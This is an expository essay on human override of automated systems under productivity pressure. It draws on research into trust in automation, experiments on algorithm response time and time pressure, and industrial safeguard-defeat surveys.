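# Human override of autonomous systems under productivity pressure

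## What overriding is and why delay invites it

A person overrides an autonomous system when they replace, stop or cancel what it is doing or would otherwise do. This happens wherever people work with such systems, such as robot arms in factories, driverless trucks in mines, cars with automatic braking, air-defence batteries, scheduling software in shops, and programs that write code. These systems usually operate under supervisory control, in which a person monitors one or more of them and intervenes when needed.

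Many of these machines halt or slow down when their sensors register a possible hazard. This is called a protective stop, and it is a false stop if there was no hazard. Either way, the lost time reduces throughput (the amount of work completed per unit of time). Quotas, deadlines, pay, short staffing and, in the armed forces, the tempo that a command sets can all create productivity pressure by making lost time a problem for the operator. Overriding the machine is often the quickest way to reduce the delay.

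The same pressure can also lead people to accept a fast machine's output without checking it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. People probably bypass the machine when it is the slow part of the job and skip the human check when that is the slow part.

### Takeover, disablement and desensitising

In a takeover, a person overrides one action or one episode and then gives control back to the system. For example, a truck halts because its sensors registered a puddle as an obstacle, and a remote operator steers it round the puddle. The operator on shift usually handles a takeover alone, and it lasts seconds or minutes.

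Disablement means switching off or defeating a function so that it stays off until someone restores it. If a fitter tapes a spare magnet over a door sensor so that a press runs with its guard open, the guard stays disabled for the next shift, whose workers may not know about the magnet. Operators, maintenance staff and supervisors can all disable a function, and it can stay disabled for years.

Desensitising means changing thresholds or settings so that a system stops, warns or brakes less often. For example, an engineer might require two sensors instead of one to register an object before a delivery robot brakes. Desensitising requires access to the software or configuration, so the people who do it are usually engineers and the managers who instruct them. A single change can affect a whole fleet until someone reverses it.

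The duration of an override matters because it affects whether the person can see the situation they are deciding about. An operator who takes over can see it, directly or at least on camera, but someone who disables a function or makes it less sensitive is deciding in advance about situations that nobody has yet seen.

### Trust, workload and confidence in one's own skill

The form an override takes does not determine whether it was a mistake. The usual terms for judging that come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Use* is a neutral term for operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, and it is a fair criticism only where the automation would have done better than the alternative. A driver who switches off a faulty system is not guilty of it. *Abuse* occurs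 when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator's job as a by-product of the automation. A firm that installs a machine with frequent false stops and doesn't change the quota would fit the description. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse by operators.

On their account, the common cause of disuse is false alarms, which often occur because the people who set the alarm ignored how rare the hazard is. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), a report by US Air Force, NASA and other authors, cites research in which frequent false alarms led pilots to deactivate critical alarm systems. One pilot in another study it cites thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn a system off.

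Trust is the usual explanation for such behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Calibration is how closely that trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and may lead to disuse. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. With poor resolution, a large improvement in the machine changes trust only slightly. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or mode. A driver who switches off automatic braking because the lane-keeping is bad in rain shows low specificity.

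But trust is an attitude and overriding is a behaviour, and Lee and See distinguish the two. In the framework they adopt, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as circumstances permit. Operators who trust a system and mean to use it may lack the time to engage it, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Hobbs and colleagues note from earlier research that very busy operators are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they distrust it.

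Operators' confidence in their own skill affects whether they override a machine, because the usual alternative is to do the task themselves. Two people with the same moderate trust in an automatic controller may act differently if one has run the process by hand for twenty years. In one driving study in Lee and See's review, drivers who trusted neither the automated hazard signs nor themselves were in a double bind, which added to their workload.

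Productivity pressure can therefore change behaviour without changing trust. A manager who raises the quota gives the operator more reason to avoid stops but no new reason to doubt the machine. Experiments that vary only the length of a machine's delay can separate the effect of pressure from the effect of trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists three ways in which people go wrong in choosing between automatic and manual control: they fail to recognise that they have a choice, misjudge what each option is worth, or knowingly pick the worse one. These categories leave room for a choice that is correct by the measures that decide the operator's pay but bad for safety.

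### Forty false stops a shift

Even a good machine can produce this situation, as an example with invented numbers shows. A machine meets 4,000 situations in a shift, and on average 1 in 10,000 is hazardous. It detects 99% of the hazards and stops falsely in 1% of the safe situations. That gives about 40 false stops a shift, which take 30 minutes in total at 45 seconds each. There are 0.4 hazards a shift on average, so in a week of five shifts the operator sees about 200 false stops and two real ones, which means that about 1% of stops are real.

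The detector is working properly. When hazards are this rare, even a small error rate in safe situations produces far more false stops than correct ones. An operator who assumes that a stop is false will be right 99 times in 100, so the assumption is well calibrated for any single stop. This does not justify switching the function off, because that decision also depends on what the one correct stop prevents.

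Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unprotected hazards injures someone, and that in the other 999 cases a colleague steps back in time or the load misses. Over 250 shifts a year, the machine encounters 100 hazards. An operator who disables the function would expect about one injury every ten years. A firm with 100 such machines would expect ten a year if the function were disabled on all of them.

Desensitising falls in between. For example, engineers might relax the threshold in a way that cuts false stops to 0.5% of safe situations but also lowers detection to 95%.

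| | As designed | Desensitised | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stops per shift | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Time lost to false stops per shift | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | none |
| Expected injuries, one machine | one in 1,000 years | one in 200 years | one in 10 years |
| Expected injuries, 100 machines | one in 10 years | one in 2 years | ten a year |

Operators and supervisors can learn little about the risk from their own experience. If injuries occur at random, an operator who disables the function has about a 90% chance of getting through the first year without one, and about a 60% chance of getting through five years. Meanwhile, the operator regains the half hour every shift, so disabling the function seems to work. An operator who leaves it on learns little more, because the machine makes about 10,000 stops a year, only about one stop in 100,000 prevents an injury, and a prevented injury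 leaves nothing to see. A supervisor in charge of five machines with the function disabled would see an average of one injury every two years, which is easy to put down to bad luck.

Only the firm as a whole has enough cases to see a pattern, and only if somebody records which functions were off at the time. Workers who have defeated a safeguard have an obvious reason not to report it. Workers also learn from one another as well as from the machine. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowing. Shop-floor gossip could just as easily overstate the rate.

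The example doesn't prove that the sensitive setting is best. Leaving the function on takes up 125 hours per machine each year and prevents about 0.1 injuries, which is roughly 1,260 machine hours for each injury prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the severity of the injury, which could be anything from bruised knuckles to death. There is also a case for making the function less sensitive. If more than about 4 in 100 operators disable the function at its original settings, the firm expects more injuries than it would if it relaxed the settings and everyone left the function on. This holds only if the relaxed settings do keep people from disabling it.

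### How work drifts towards the boundary

A whole workplace can reach the same point as the operator in the example without anyone choosing it. Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) gives the best-known account of how this happens, based on decades of research into industrial risk. Rasmussen describes a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the firm fails economically, and beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and crossing it irreversibly may be an accident.

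Inside this space workers have considerable freedom, and they keep trying small variations in how they work. Rasmussen compares these to the Brownian movement of molecules in a gas. But the variations drift in one direction, because workers discover which ones take less effort and management makes clear which ones cost less. These effort and cost gradients push work away from overwork and bankruptcy, and so towards the safety boundary. A false stop adds both effort and cost, because the operator has to deal with it and the firm loses output.

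Layers of protection make the drift harder to notice. In a system with several defences, breaching one has no immediate visible effect, and a worker's danger depends on which other defences other people have breached. In the worked example, only 1 unprotected hazard in 1,000 led to an injury because alert colleagues, clear walkways and a second guard prevented the rest. If staff cuts left fewer colleagues and somebody stacked pallets in the walkway, the figure might rise to 1 in 200. The operator who disabled the machine years earlier, based on the old figure, would have no way of knowing that the odds had changed.

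Rasmussen's evidence comes from court reports on disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. In the ferry case, he traces decisions about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbour berths and sailing schedules to different people, each of whom was trying to be cost-effective in their own department and could not see the whole. His reading of those accidents is persuasive. But his model predicts only the direction in which firms drift, not the rate, and his evidence cannot show how many firms drift just as far without an accident, or drift part of the way and stop, because such firms do not end up in court reports.

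Rasmussen points out that workers rarely follow instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by doing so. Even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, and their violations look quite rational given the workload and the time available. An investigator can therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a rule shortly before an accident, but without that person's error the accident would probably have started some other way. Rasmussen expects little lasting benefit from safety campaigns unless they are as continuous as the cost pressure. People are also tempted to use up wider safety margins. He prefers to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it and let them practise coping there. In the worked example, that could mean giving every operator the injury figures for all 100 machines.

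### When the operator is right

Drift explains why people override too much, but some accidents happen because nobody overrode at all. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot and failed to take control as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

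*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automated systems still need a human operator. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them make errors of their own, and still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Written procedures do not cover every case, so somebody has to fill in the gaps. Strauch (2017), a former US National Transportation Safety Board staff member who reviewed the paper's influence, argues more generally that complex designs contain unrecognised flaws, and that someone must be available when one of them matters.

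Operators may also have information that the system lacks. Lee and See quote a boiler operator from earlier fieldwork who used to judge the boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, while other men went by smell. If no sensor measures those things, an operator who overrides the controller because the fire looks wrong may be better informed than the controller.

This argument supports takeovers much more strongly than the other forms of override. An operator who looks at a stopped machine, sees a plastic bag and waves the machine on is using knowledge of that particular case. In the worked example, if looking and restarting takes 10 seconds instead of 45, the 40 false stops take under 7 minutes a shift and the protection stays in place. But after 200 plastic bags in a week, it is tempting to press restart before looking. An operator who does so every time has in effect disabled the function,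 although the records will show only takeovers. To justify actually disabling the function, the operator would have to know that it does more harm than good across all future situations.

Operators also override for reasons that have little to do with delay. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She connects this with the importance of skill, which gives workers status and the knowledge that they can take over if they must. Operators also need skill to take over well, and automation gradually weakens it. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to learn what the process was doing, but a person who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act without that preparation and with very little information. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a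 short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, giving them practice on a simulator, though both take time out of the working day.

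## Experiments on slow machines and hurried people

Most experiments on slow machines use an algorithm that gives advice on a screen, so people can override it only by ignoring the advice. Researchers vary how long the algorithm takes and measure whether people trust or follow it less.

### Slow colleagues and slow algorithms

The most direct evidence that slowness lowers trust comes from Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. They ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. In each of the first two, about 300 people imagined that they were predicting student performance or product sales and had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. Each participant rated the accuracy of six predictions, three described as arriving "immediately" or in a couple of seconds, and three "after a long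 pause" or similar. Participants rated the colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than the fast ones, but the algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate.

The penalty for the algorithm was small. In two studies by Efendić and colleagues, slowness lowered the algorithm's accuracy rating by 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations and raised the colleague's by 0.25 and 0.15. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small. The contrast was sharper in a third study, of 486 people, where slowness raised the colleague's average rating on a seven-point scale from 3.34 to 4.85 but lowered the algorithm's only from 4.91 to 4.69.

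Efendić and colleagues explain this in terms of effort and difficulty. In the third study, 81% of participants thought that predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. They expected a better prediction from a colleague who had made more effort, but the algorithm's effort didn't affect how accurate they thought it was. This explains why people don't think better of an algorithm for being slow, but not why they think worse of it. The researchers can only suggest that people may suspect a slow algorithm of having bugs.

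In two further studies of 100 people each, they varied the difficulty directly by telling participants that a prediction rested on nine or ten pieces of information (easy) or on one or two (very difficult). Slower predictions now seemed more accurate when the task was difficult. Slowness had no significant effect on ratings of the algorithm taken by itself.

The penalty for slowness grew with experience. In another study, 236 people rated twelve football predictions from an algorithm that was always fast or always slow. They rated the slow algorithm 0.44 points lower than the fast one on the first prediction and 0.78 points lower on the last, almost entirely because the slow algorithm's ratings fell. A separate study suggests that slowness puts people off more than speed attracts them. Compared with when they knew nothing about an algorithm's speed, participants were more willing to drop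 it and ask a colleague if it was slow, and about as willing if it was fast.

In the last study, participants chose three of twelve football predictions and earned five pence for each one that came true. Each prediction was shown with a response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of the choices. The share was 68% among Americans and 59% among Britons, who knew the league better, so people may rely more on speed when they have little other information.

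But the participants only read about the delays. The result also had an exception in a supplementary study, where people who believed the algorithm had average expertise rated its predictions as more accurate when they came slowly, just as they did with a human.

### When people actually wait

Making people wait can improve their judgement. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) gave people simple visual recognition tasks and advice from algorithms that differed in speed and quality. Participants followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the algorithms were slower. In interviews, they said they used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare it with how the algorithm might have reached its own. In Lee and See's terms, the delay improved the resolution of their trust.

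Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) also found a benefit in *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*. In their laboratory experiment with 116 students, who had a financial incentive to do well, long response times were associated with less algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it would help. This held for both tasks that call for quick intuition and tasks that call for slow reasoning.

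Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) found a third result with chatbots. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, 240 people wrote and edited short texts with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each answer, and each person experienced only one delay. On a seven-point scale, average ratings for thoughtfulness rose from 5.76 at 2 seconds to 6.09 at 9 seconds and 6.11 at 20. Ratings for usefulness were higher at 9 seconds than at 2. Trust ratings, the number of prompts people sent and how often they copied the answers did not differ significantly between delays.

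Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* presents the experiment as a sign that slowdowns can promote trust, a stronger claim than the trust ratings support. It also describes the answers as identical across the delays, although the same model generated them live in response to whatever people typed. Among the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking, and 14% suspected a technical fault. *Watching AI Think* (2026) describes a similar reaction to chatbots that display their "thinking". Participants saw the time as effort, and those using a chatbot that offered expert suggestions spoke of trusting it more.

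The kind of task explains some of the disagreement. If people think that writing a slogan or weighing up a job offer is hard for a machine, the effort account predicts that they will see a pause as a sign of care. But it explains Park's experiment less well. Efendić and colleagues give image recognition as an example of a task that is hard for algorithms, so slowness should have made all of Park's algorithms look better, but people followed the bad ones less.

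A more promising difference is that Park's participants really waited. They could use the delay to form an estimate and check the advice against it, while reading the words "after a long pause" gives no extra time to think. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same advice and having one read about a ten-second delay and the other sit through it.

These participants also lost very little by waiting. Tan's participants sent five or six prompts each, so even those with the longest delay waited about two minutes in a session of around 25 minutes, for a fixed payment of $4. They also could not cut the wait short, because the program disabled the buttons until the answer came. An operator facing a stopped machine, by contrast, has a restart button and perhaps a quota. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people with deadlines might be less patient. There were some signs of impatience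 at 20 seconds. Of the 12 people who described changing how they used the chatbot because of the delay, 7 were in the slowest groups, and one of them tried to keep prompts to a minimum out of annoyance.

### A queue in which waiting costs money

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) report an experiment in which time had a price. Roughly 400 people, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, recommended jokes to simulated customers. For each one, the participant saw the customer's ratings of four jokes, on a scale from −10 to 10, and picked one of eight others. In most conditions, participants could press a button to see an algorithm's suggestion, which was based on the same four ratings and a database of other people's tastes.

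The session had five rounds of five minutes each. Participants earned more when the customer liked the joke and when less time had passed since the customer joined the line. In an example from Snyder and colleagues' instructions to participants, a customer who waits 23.5 seconds and rates the joke 6.5 is worth 16 cents. Participants earned nothing for customers still in line at the end of a round.

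At high load, a new customer arrived every 8 seconds on average. A participant who took 10 seconds over each one would serve 30 in a round while about 37 arrived, so the line would keep growing. Thinking longer about one customer also delays everyone behind them. With five people waiting behind the customer being served, 4 extra seconds of thought add 24 seconds of waiting across all six. A worker whose machine has stopped while pallets pile up behind it is in a similar position.

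Snyder and colleagues had participants recommend jokes under varying load, with a superior algorithm, an inferior one or none. Participants were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when the algorithm was better and when the load was high. Those with the superior algorithm made better recommendations than those with none. Those with the inferior one did slightly worse than they would have without it, which is a mild case of misuse.

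Speed improved much less. Customers got through faster with an algorithm than without one only when the load was high and the algorithm was superior, even though participants in every condition would have earned more by working faster. Under high load with the superior algorithm, people who used the advice used it more quickly, and they became especially fast in the later rounds as they increasingly defaulted to it.

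A participant can therefore follow advice without following it quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that choosing a joke unaided takes 12 seconds. A participant might click the algorithm's button and submit its choice after 3 seconds, or see its choice, read the other seven jokes anyway and submit the same one after 12 seconds. Both count as following the advice, but the quick click saves 9 seconds by skipping the reading that could catch a bad suggestion.

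The Michigan researchers describe the slow kind as an aversion to using algorithms for fast decisions. That description seems fair for jokes, where the extra thought cost people money. But if a bad suggestion could injure someone, the extra nine seconds might be the only protection left. Managers need to record how long staff take, as well as how often they accept a machine's output, to have some idea of whether staff are checking it. Keppler suggests that firms decide beforehand whether an algorithm is meant to make workers faster or more accurate.

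### Advice under time pressure

Time pressure generally makes people rely more on automation. In earlier experiments with simulated drone images, hurried participants depended more on an automated aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had an unreliable one. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of the two experiments, even with the reliable aid, and the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The aid could offset some of the harm from time pressure, but only when people saw its advice after making their own assessment.

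But this order takes longer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop and colleagues, 2023) compared advice given before the person's own decision, advice given after it, and a mixture. Under time pressure, people who got the advice first were significantly faster than the others. So a firm that wants more decisions an hour has a reason to show the advice first, although Rieger and Manzey's results favour showing it second. Showing it second doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. Swaroop and colleagues found that overreliance on advice given afterwards rose marginally under pressure, though they caution that this probably depended on how rushed people were at each step.

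They also found that participants who had worked under time pressure performed in much the same way later in the study, when the pressure was off. If the same happens in workplaces, a rush before a deadline could change how people use a machine in the quiet weeks that follow, though a single experimental session is weak evidence for an effect lasting that long.

Similar results come from tasks closer to security and military work. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that hurried people relied more on automated face recognition. It says this matters because passport officers reportedly have target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. In an earlier study the paper cites, people matched faces with about 60% accuracy after seeing them for 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% after 2 seconds, so someone who has had only a glimpse has less basis for disagreeing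 with the machine.

*Effects of Time Pressure* tested people in a simulation of strike planning, where they had to match missiles to missions and the time requirements changed towards the end. Under time pressure, they used the automation significantly more often, but the way they solved the problem showed no statistically significant change, so usage counts alone would have suggested a bigger change in their work than the researchers detected.

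*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three online experiments in which people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice, relative to other people's opinions, as the task became harder. Rushing usually makes a task harder, so some of the extra reliance on algorithms under time pressure may come from difficulty.

### A robot that asks for help

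Advice experiments leave out an important part of supervisory control, which is that the machine acts while the person has something else to do. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) includes it. Participants watched a simulated robot arm collect items from grocery shelves while they used a mouse to keep a cursor on a moving ball. The robot sometimes stopped and asked for help, and the participant then had to steer it with a joystick. Participants could also take over by interrupting the robot whenever it was working by itself.

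The robot succeeded on 96% of easy picks and 75% of hard ones, where an obstacle blocked its path. A pick that the robot completed alone earned 3 points, a request for help earned 1, an interruption earned none, and a failure lost 4. Even on hard picks, leaving the robot alone earned an average of 1.25 points (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4), more than interrupting it. Participants also missed their target on the ball every time they interrupted. Some still interrupted, which was disuse under the scoring rules.

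After each of the 60 picks, participants rated their trust in the robot on an 11-point scale. Mangalindan and Srivastava then fitted an equation in which trust after a pick equals 0.92 times the previous trust plus an amount that depends on what happened. The last column of the table shows what the equation implies for someone who starts with a trust of 7, close to the average.

| What happened | Average trust afterwards (easy pick, hard pick) | Implied change from a trust of 7 (easy pick, hard pick) |
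|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 7.38, 7.36 | +0.20, +0.22 |
| Robot asked for help | 7.30, 6.98 | −0.30, −0.04 |
| Robot failed | 6.36, 6.68 | −0.94, −0.99 |
| Participant interrupted | 5.00, 6.29 | −0.68, −0.68 |

Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can increase and repair trust, but their equation supports this only when trust is already fairly low. In the equation, a request adds 0.52 to trust on a hard pick and 0.26 on an easy one, but trust also loses 8% at each step. Trust therefore rises only if it starts below 6.5 on a hard pick or 3.25 on an easy one. At ordinary levels, a request on a hard pick barely lowers trust. A request on an easy pick lowers it more, perhaps because it looks as unnecessary as a false stop. Both kinds of request lower trust far less than a failure does.

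Participants' attention to their own task seems to have mattered more than their trust in the robot. Mangalindan and Srivastava also modelled the chance that a participant would interrupt the robot, using trust and a measure of engagement with the ball task, which they scored from 0 to 10. For a hard pick, with trust at 7 and engagement at 8, the model gives about a 13% chance of an interruption. This rises to 18% if trust drops by two points, and to 25% if engagement drops by two points instead. On easy picks, the chance stays around 1% throughout.

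Requests for help also did surprisingly little harm to the other task. In most cases, modeled engagement with the ball was higher when the robot asked for help than when it worked alone. Mangalindan and Srivastava explain that the robot stayed still after asking for help, so people could finish with the ball before picking up the joystick. These participants controlled how long the robot waited, which Tan's participants could not do. In a warehouse, though, a waiting robot might block the aisle. The study had only 11 participants, all students paid a flat $15, so these figures are suggestive at best.

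### What researchers have tried in order to improve calibration

Many attempts to improve how people use algorithms start from algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. But tests have not always found aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, though experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did. Their paper, *Algorithm appreciation*, traces the belief in aversion partly to anecdotes, such as the hostility of clinical psychologists in the 1950s to evidence that simple formulas could beat their judgement.

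One remedy is to let people adjust the machine's output. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published evidence that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its results, even slightly. When a machine stops too often, an operator who can shorten a slowdown by a few seconds, within limits set by an engineer, might be less tempted to disable the function. However, if a little control makes people accept good and bad algorithms alike, it will also lead them to rely on algorithms they should override.

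Another approach is to teach people about the algorithm. Cheng, Wang and colleagues had 199 people use different explanation interfaces to learn how a university admissions algorithm works. Knowing how an algorithm works is useful, but an operator mostly needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. In some experiments, people rejected the better recommender even after seeing accuracy figures. Practice may do more, since Snyder's participants came to rely on the superior algorithm over successive rounds. Snyder argues that firms can't expect efficiency until workers have had time to see an algorithm perform well.

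Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, note that operators can use an aid more accurately when it is more transparent, and that time pressure can reduce that accuracy. Transparency here means telling people more about what the automation is doing and why. Mangalindan and Srivastava cite research in which the additional information also increased workload, a drawback for someone already rushed.

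Park's slow algorithm is the most convincing of these measures, because people followed good advice more and bad advice less. It is also the one that a firm short of time would be hardest to persuade to adopt. Delays can also mislead users. If people rate a chatbot's answers as more thoughtful because they waited 9 seconds, a designer could add a pause to make poor answers look better. Tan and colleagues raise this danger and suggest telling users when a designer has set the pace on purpose.

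### From the screen to the shop floor

Snyder's queue experiment comes closest to physical work under a quota, because customers kept arriving and waiting cost participants money. The algorithm was the faster option, and high load pushed participants towards it. Hurried people probably choose whatever gets the work moving, so the same pressure would presumably push them away from a machine that had stopped, but the experiment did not test this.

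Ignoring advice is also different from overriding a protective stop. A participant who rejects a prediction and uses their own judgement risks, at worst, an unfunny joke or a five-pence loss on a bet, whereas an operator who restarts a machine may set a heavy arm moving near someone's head. Some people would be more careful with that at stake, so the experiments may overstate how readily people would override a stop. They may also understate it, because the participants had no supervisor asking why the line had stopped and no colleagues telling them that everyone ignores the alarm.

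The experiments deal only with single decisions, so they are most relevant to takeovers. Participants could not disable a function for the next shift or change the settings on a whole fleet. The experiments are also short. Efendić and colleagues found that ratings of a slow algorithm declined over twelve predictions, whereas the operator in the earlier worked example sits through 200 false stops a week. Over a longer period, ratings might keep falling, or the operator might get used to the stops and plan other work around them.

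Real hazards also injure people too rarely to study in a laboratory session. An experiment with the odds in the worked example would almost always end before anyone was hurt, so researchers make failures common. Mangalindan and Srivastava's robot failed on a quarter of its hard picks, and participants saw each failure within seconds. Within an hour they could learn the consequences of leaving the robot alone, whereas a worker with a disabled safeguard could not learn the consequences of leaving it disabled that quickly.

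## Factory machines whose safeguards are defeated

Firms fence off most industrial robots, which can move quickly and powerfully through a large space. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, robot programs are often complex, and some movements happen so rarely that people nearby may not expect them. People who have to enter the fenced area, or reach into any other dangerous machine, depend on devices that stop the machine and procedures that keep it stopped.

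### What the safeguards do and how long they take

An interlock connects a guard, such as a gate or door, to the machine's controls. The machine stops when the guard opens and can't start until the guard closes. A light curtain does a similar job with beams of light across an opening. The machine makes a protective stop when anything interrupts the beams.

An interlocked gate protects the people inside only while it stays open. If a colleague shuts the gate and restarts the line, the robots can move again. To prevent this, lockout/tagout requires workers to cut off the machine's energy and lock it off before anyone enters, and to attach a tag warning others not to restore it.

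OSHRC's *JOON, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a judge's ruling for the US commission that hears disputes over workplace safety citations, describes a typical entry procedure at Ajin's car-parts plant in Alabama. A worker puts the robots on hold at a control panel, switches them to manual mode and presses two more buttons. The worker then slides a handle to open the gate, which sets off a buzzer. Everyone going in puts their own lock on the gate, and nobody can close it until the last person has come out and removed their lock.

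A light curtain usually causes the least delay, because nobody has to open anything. With an interlocked door, the operator may have to wait for the machine to stop and then restart its cycle. Lockout takes the longest, though the job may be very small. At Ajin, for example, welding dust settled on the part-detecting sensors, and workers cleared a sensor by removing the part and wiping the dust off by hand.

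Suppose, with invented numbers, that fixing a fault takes 20 seconds, while locking out, unlocking and restarting the machine take 3 minutes in total. If the cell has ten such faults in a shift, the team spends just over 3 minutes on repairs and half an hour on lockout and restarting. If four people go in, each has to fit and remove a lock, and the line stays stopped until the last lock is off.

An interlock rarely stops the robots by mistake. It is designed to stop them when somebody opens the gate. Workers more often complain that the precaution is unnecessary this time, because the job takes a few seconds and the machine is standing still anyway.

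Defeating an interlock overrides the machine by disabling one of its functions. Skipping a lockout isn't strictly an override, because lockout is a procedure that people carry out. But the two have the same appeal for a team that is behind on its quota.

### The German estimate of 2006

The most commonly quoted figure, that more than a third of safeguards are defeated, comes from a study by the German accident insurers, which insure firms against workplace injuries and also inspect them. On average, survey respondents estimated that 14% of protective devices were permanently defeated and 23% temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*).

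In 2004 the researchers gave a short questionnaire to 940 people, many of them at training centres, instead of counting the devices. About 65% were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were course participants from the shop floor or management. Accident statistics could not replace a survey because they did not record whether someone had defeated a safeguard. The insurers for the metal industry alone covered about 133,000 firms, and according to the full report from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, examining them all would have kept the inspectors from their other work for years.

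The questionnaire, which DGUV reprints, asks what percentage of protective devices are defeated "in your opinion". The widely quoted 37% is therefore the sum of two average opinions, and it applies only to metalworking firms. Company safety specialists put the figure at just under a third, lower than the group as a whole. They may know their machines better than a visiting inspector does, but they also have more reason to play the problem down.

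Respondents also said which jobs made people defeat safeguards. They could name several.

| Job | Respondents who named it (of 940) |
|---|---|
| Clearing faults in the machine | 423 |
| Setting the machine up | 372 |
| Clearing faults in the flow of work | 331 |
| Changing tools | 279 |
| Cleaning and maintenance | 196 |
| Normal automatic operation | 143 |

Most of these jobs interrupt production, so people want to finish them quickly. They also often need to see or touch parts of the machine that the guard covers.

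Inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire whenever they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out. The questionnaires covered 202 machines, mostly machining centres, presses, and computer-controlled mills and lathes, and 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later. The sample probably contains too many obvious cases, since inspectors are less likely to notice a change in software.

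When workers had defeated a safeguard for a particular job, they left it defeated during automatic operation in 69% of cases. A later DGUV publication warns that a safeguard defeated for a rare job can stay that way permanently. But in roughly 30 to 40% of cases involving setup or automatic operation, workers had no safe way to do the job on the machine with the safeguard working.

### Time, visibility and tolerant supervisors

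The 940 respondents could give reasons in their own words. About 43% of the answers concerned time: saving time (22%), pressure of time or performance (14%), and higher output (7%).

Visibility mattered more on the 202 machines themselves. Inspectors and staff rated how much each safeguard got in the way, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much). Restricting the view of the work averaged 2.6, and slowing the pace of work averaged 2.01. About a quarter of respondents said operators gained faster work or higher productivity by defeating the safeguard, and a similar share said they gained a better view. The two are hard to separate, because an operator who can't see the tool cutting may have to stop the machine to check it. Still, relaxing a quota without fixing a window that is too small to see through would remove only part of the motive.

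Inspectors thought the machines with defeated safeguards were much more dangerous than operators did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the hazard at 4.23 on average, compared with 2.53 for operators. More than half the inspectors rated it high or very high, but only 9% of the operators did. The report attributes this difference to the way a thousand shifts without an accident persuade people that there will never be one.

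The researchers treat the inspectors' rating as roughly correct, which is reasonable because inspectors see many firms, though they also visit the sites of accidents. The machines had 27 recorded accidents and 13 recorded near misses. The researchers could not attribute all of these to the defeated safeguards, and they had no comparison group of similar machines with working safeguards.

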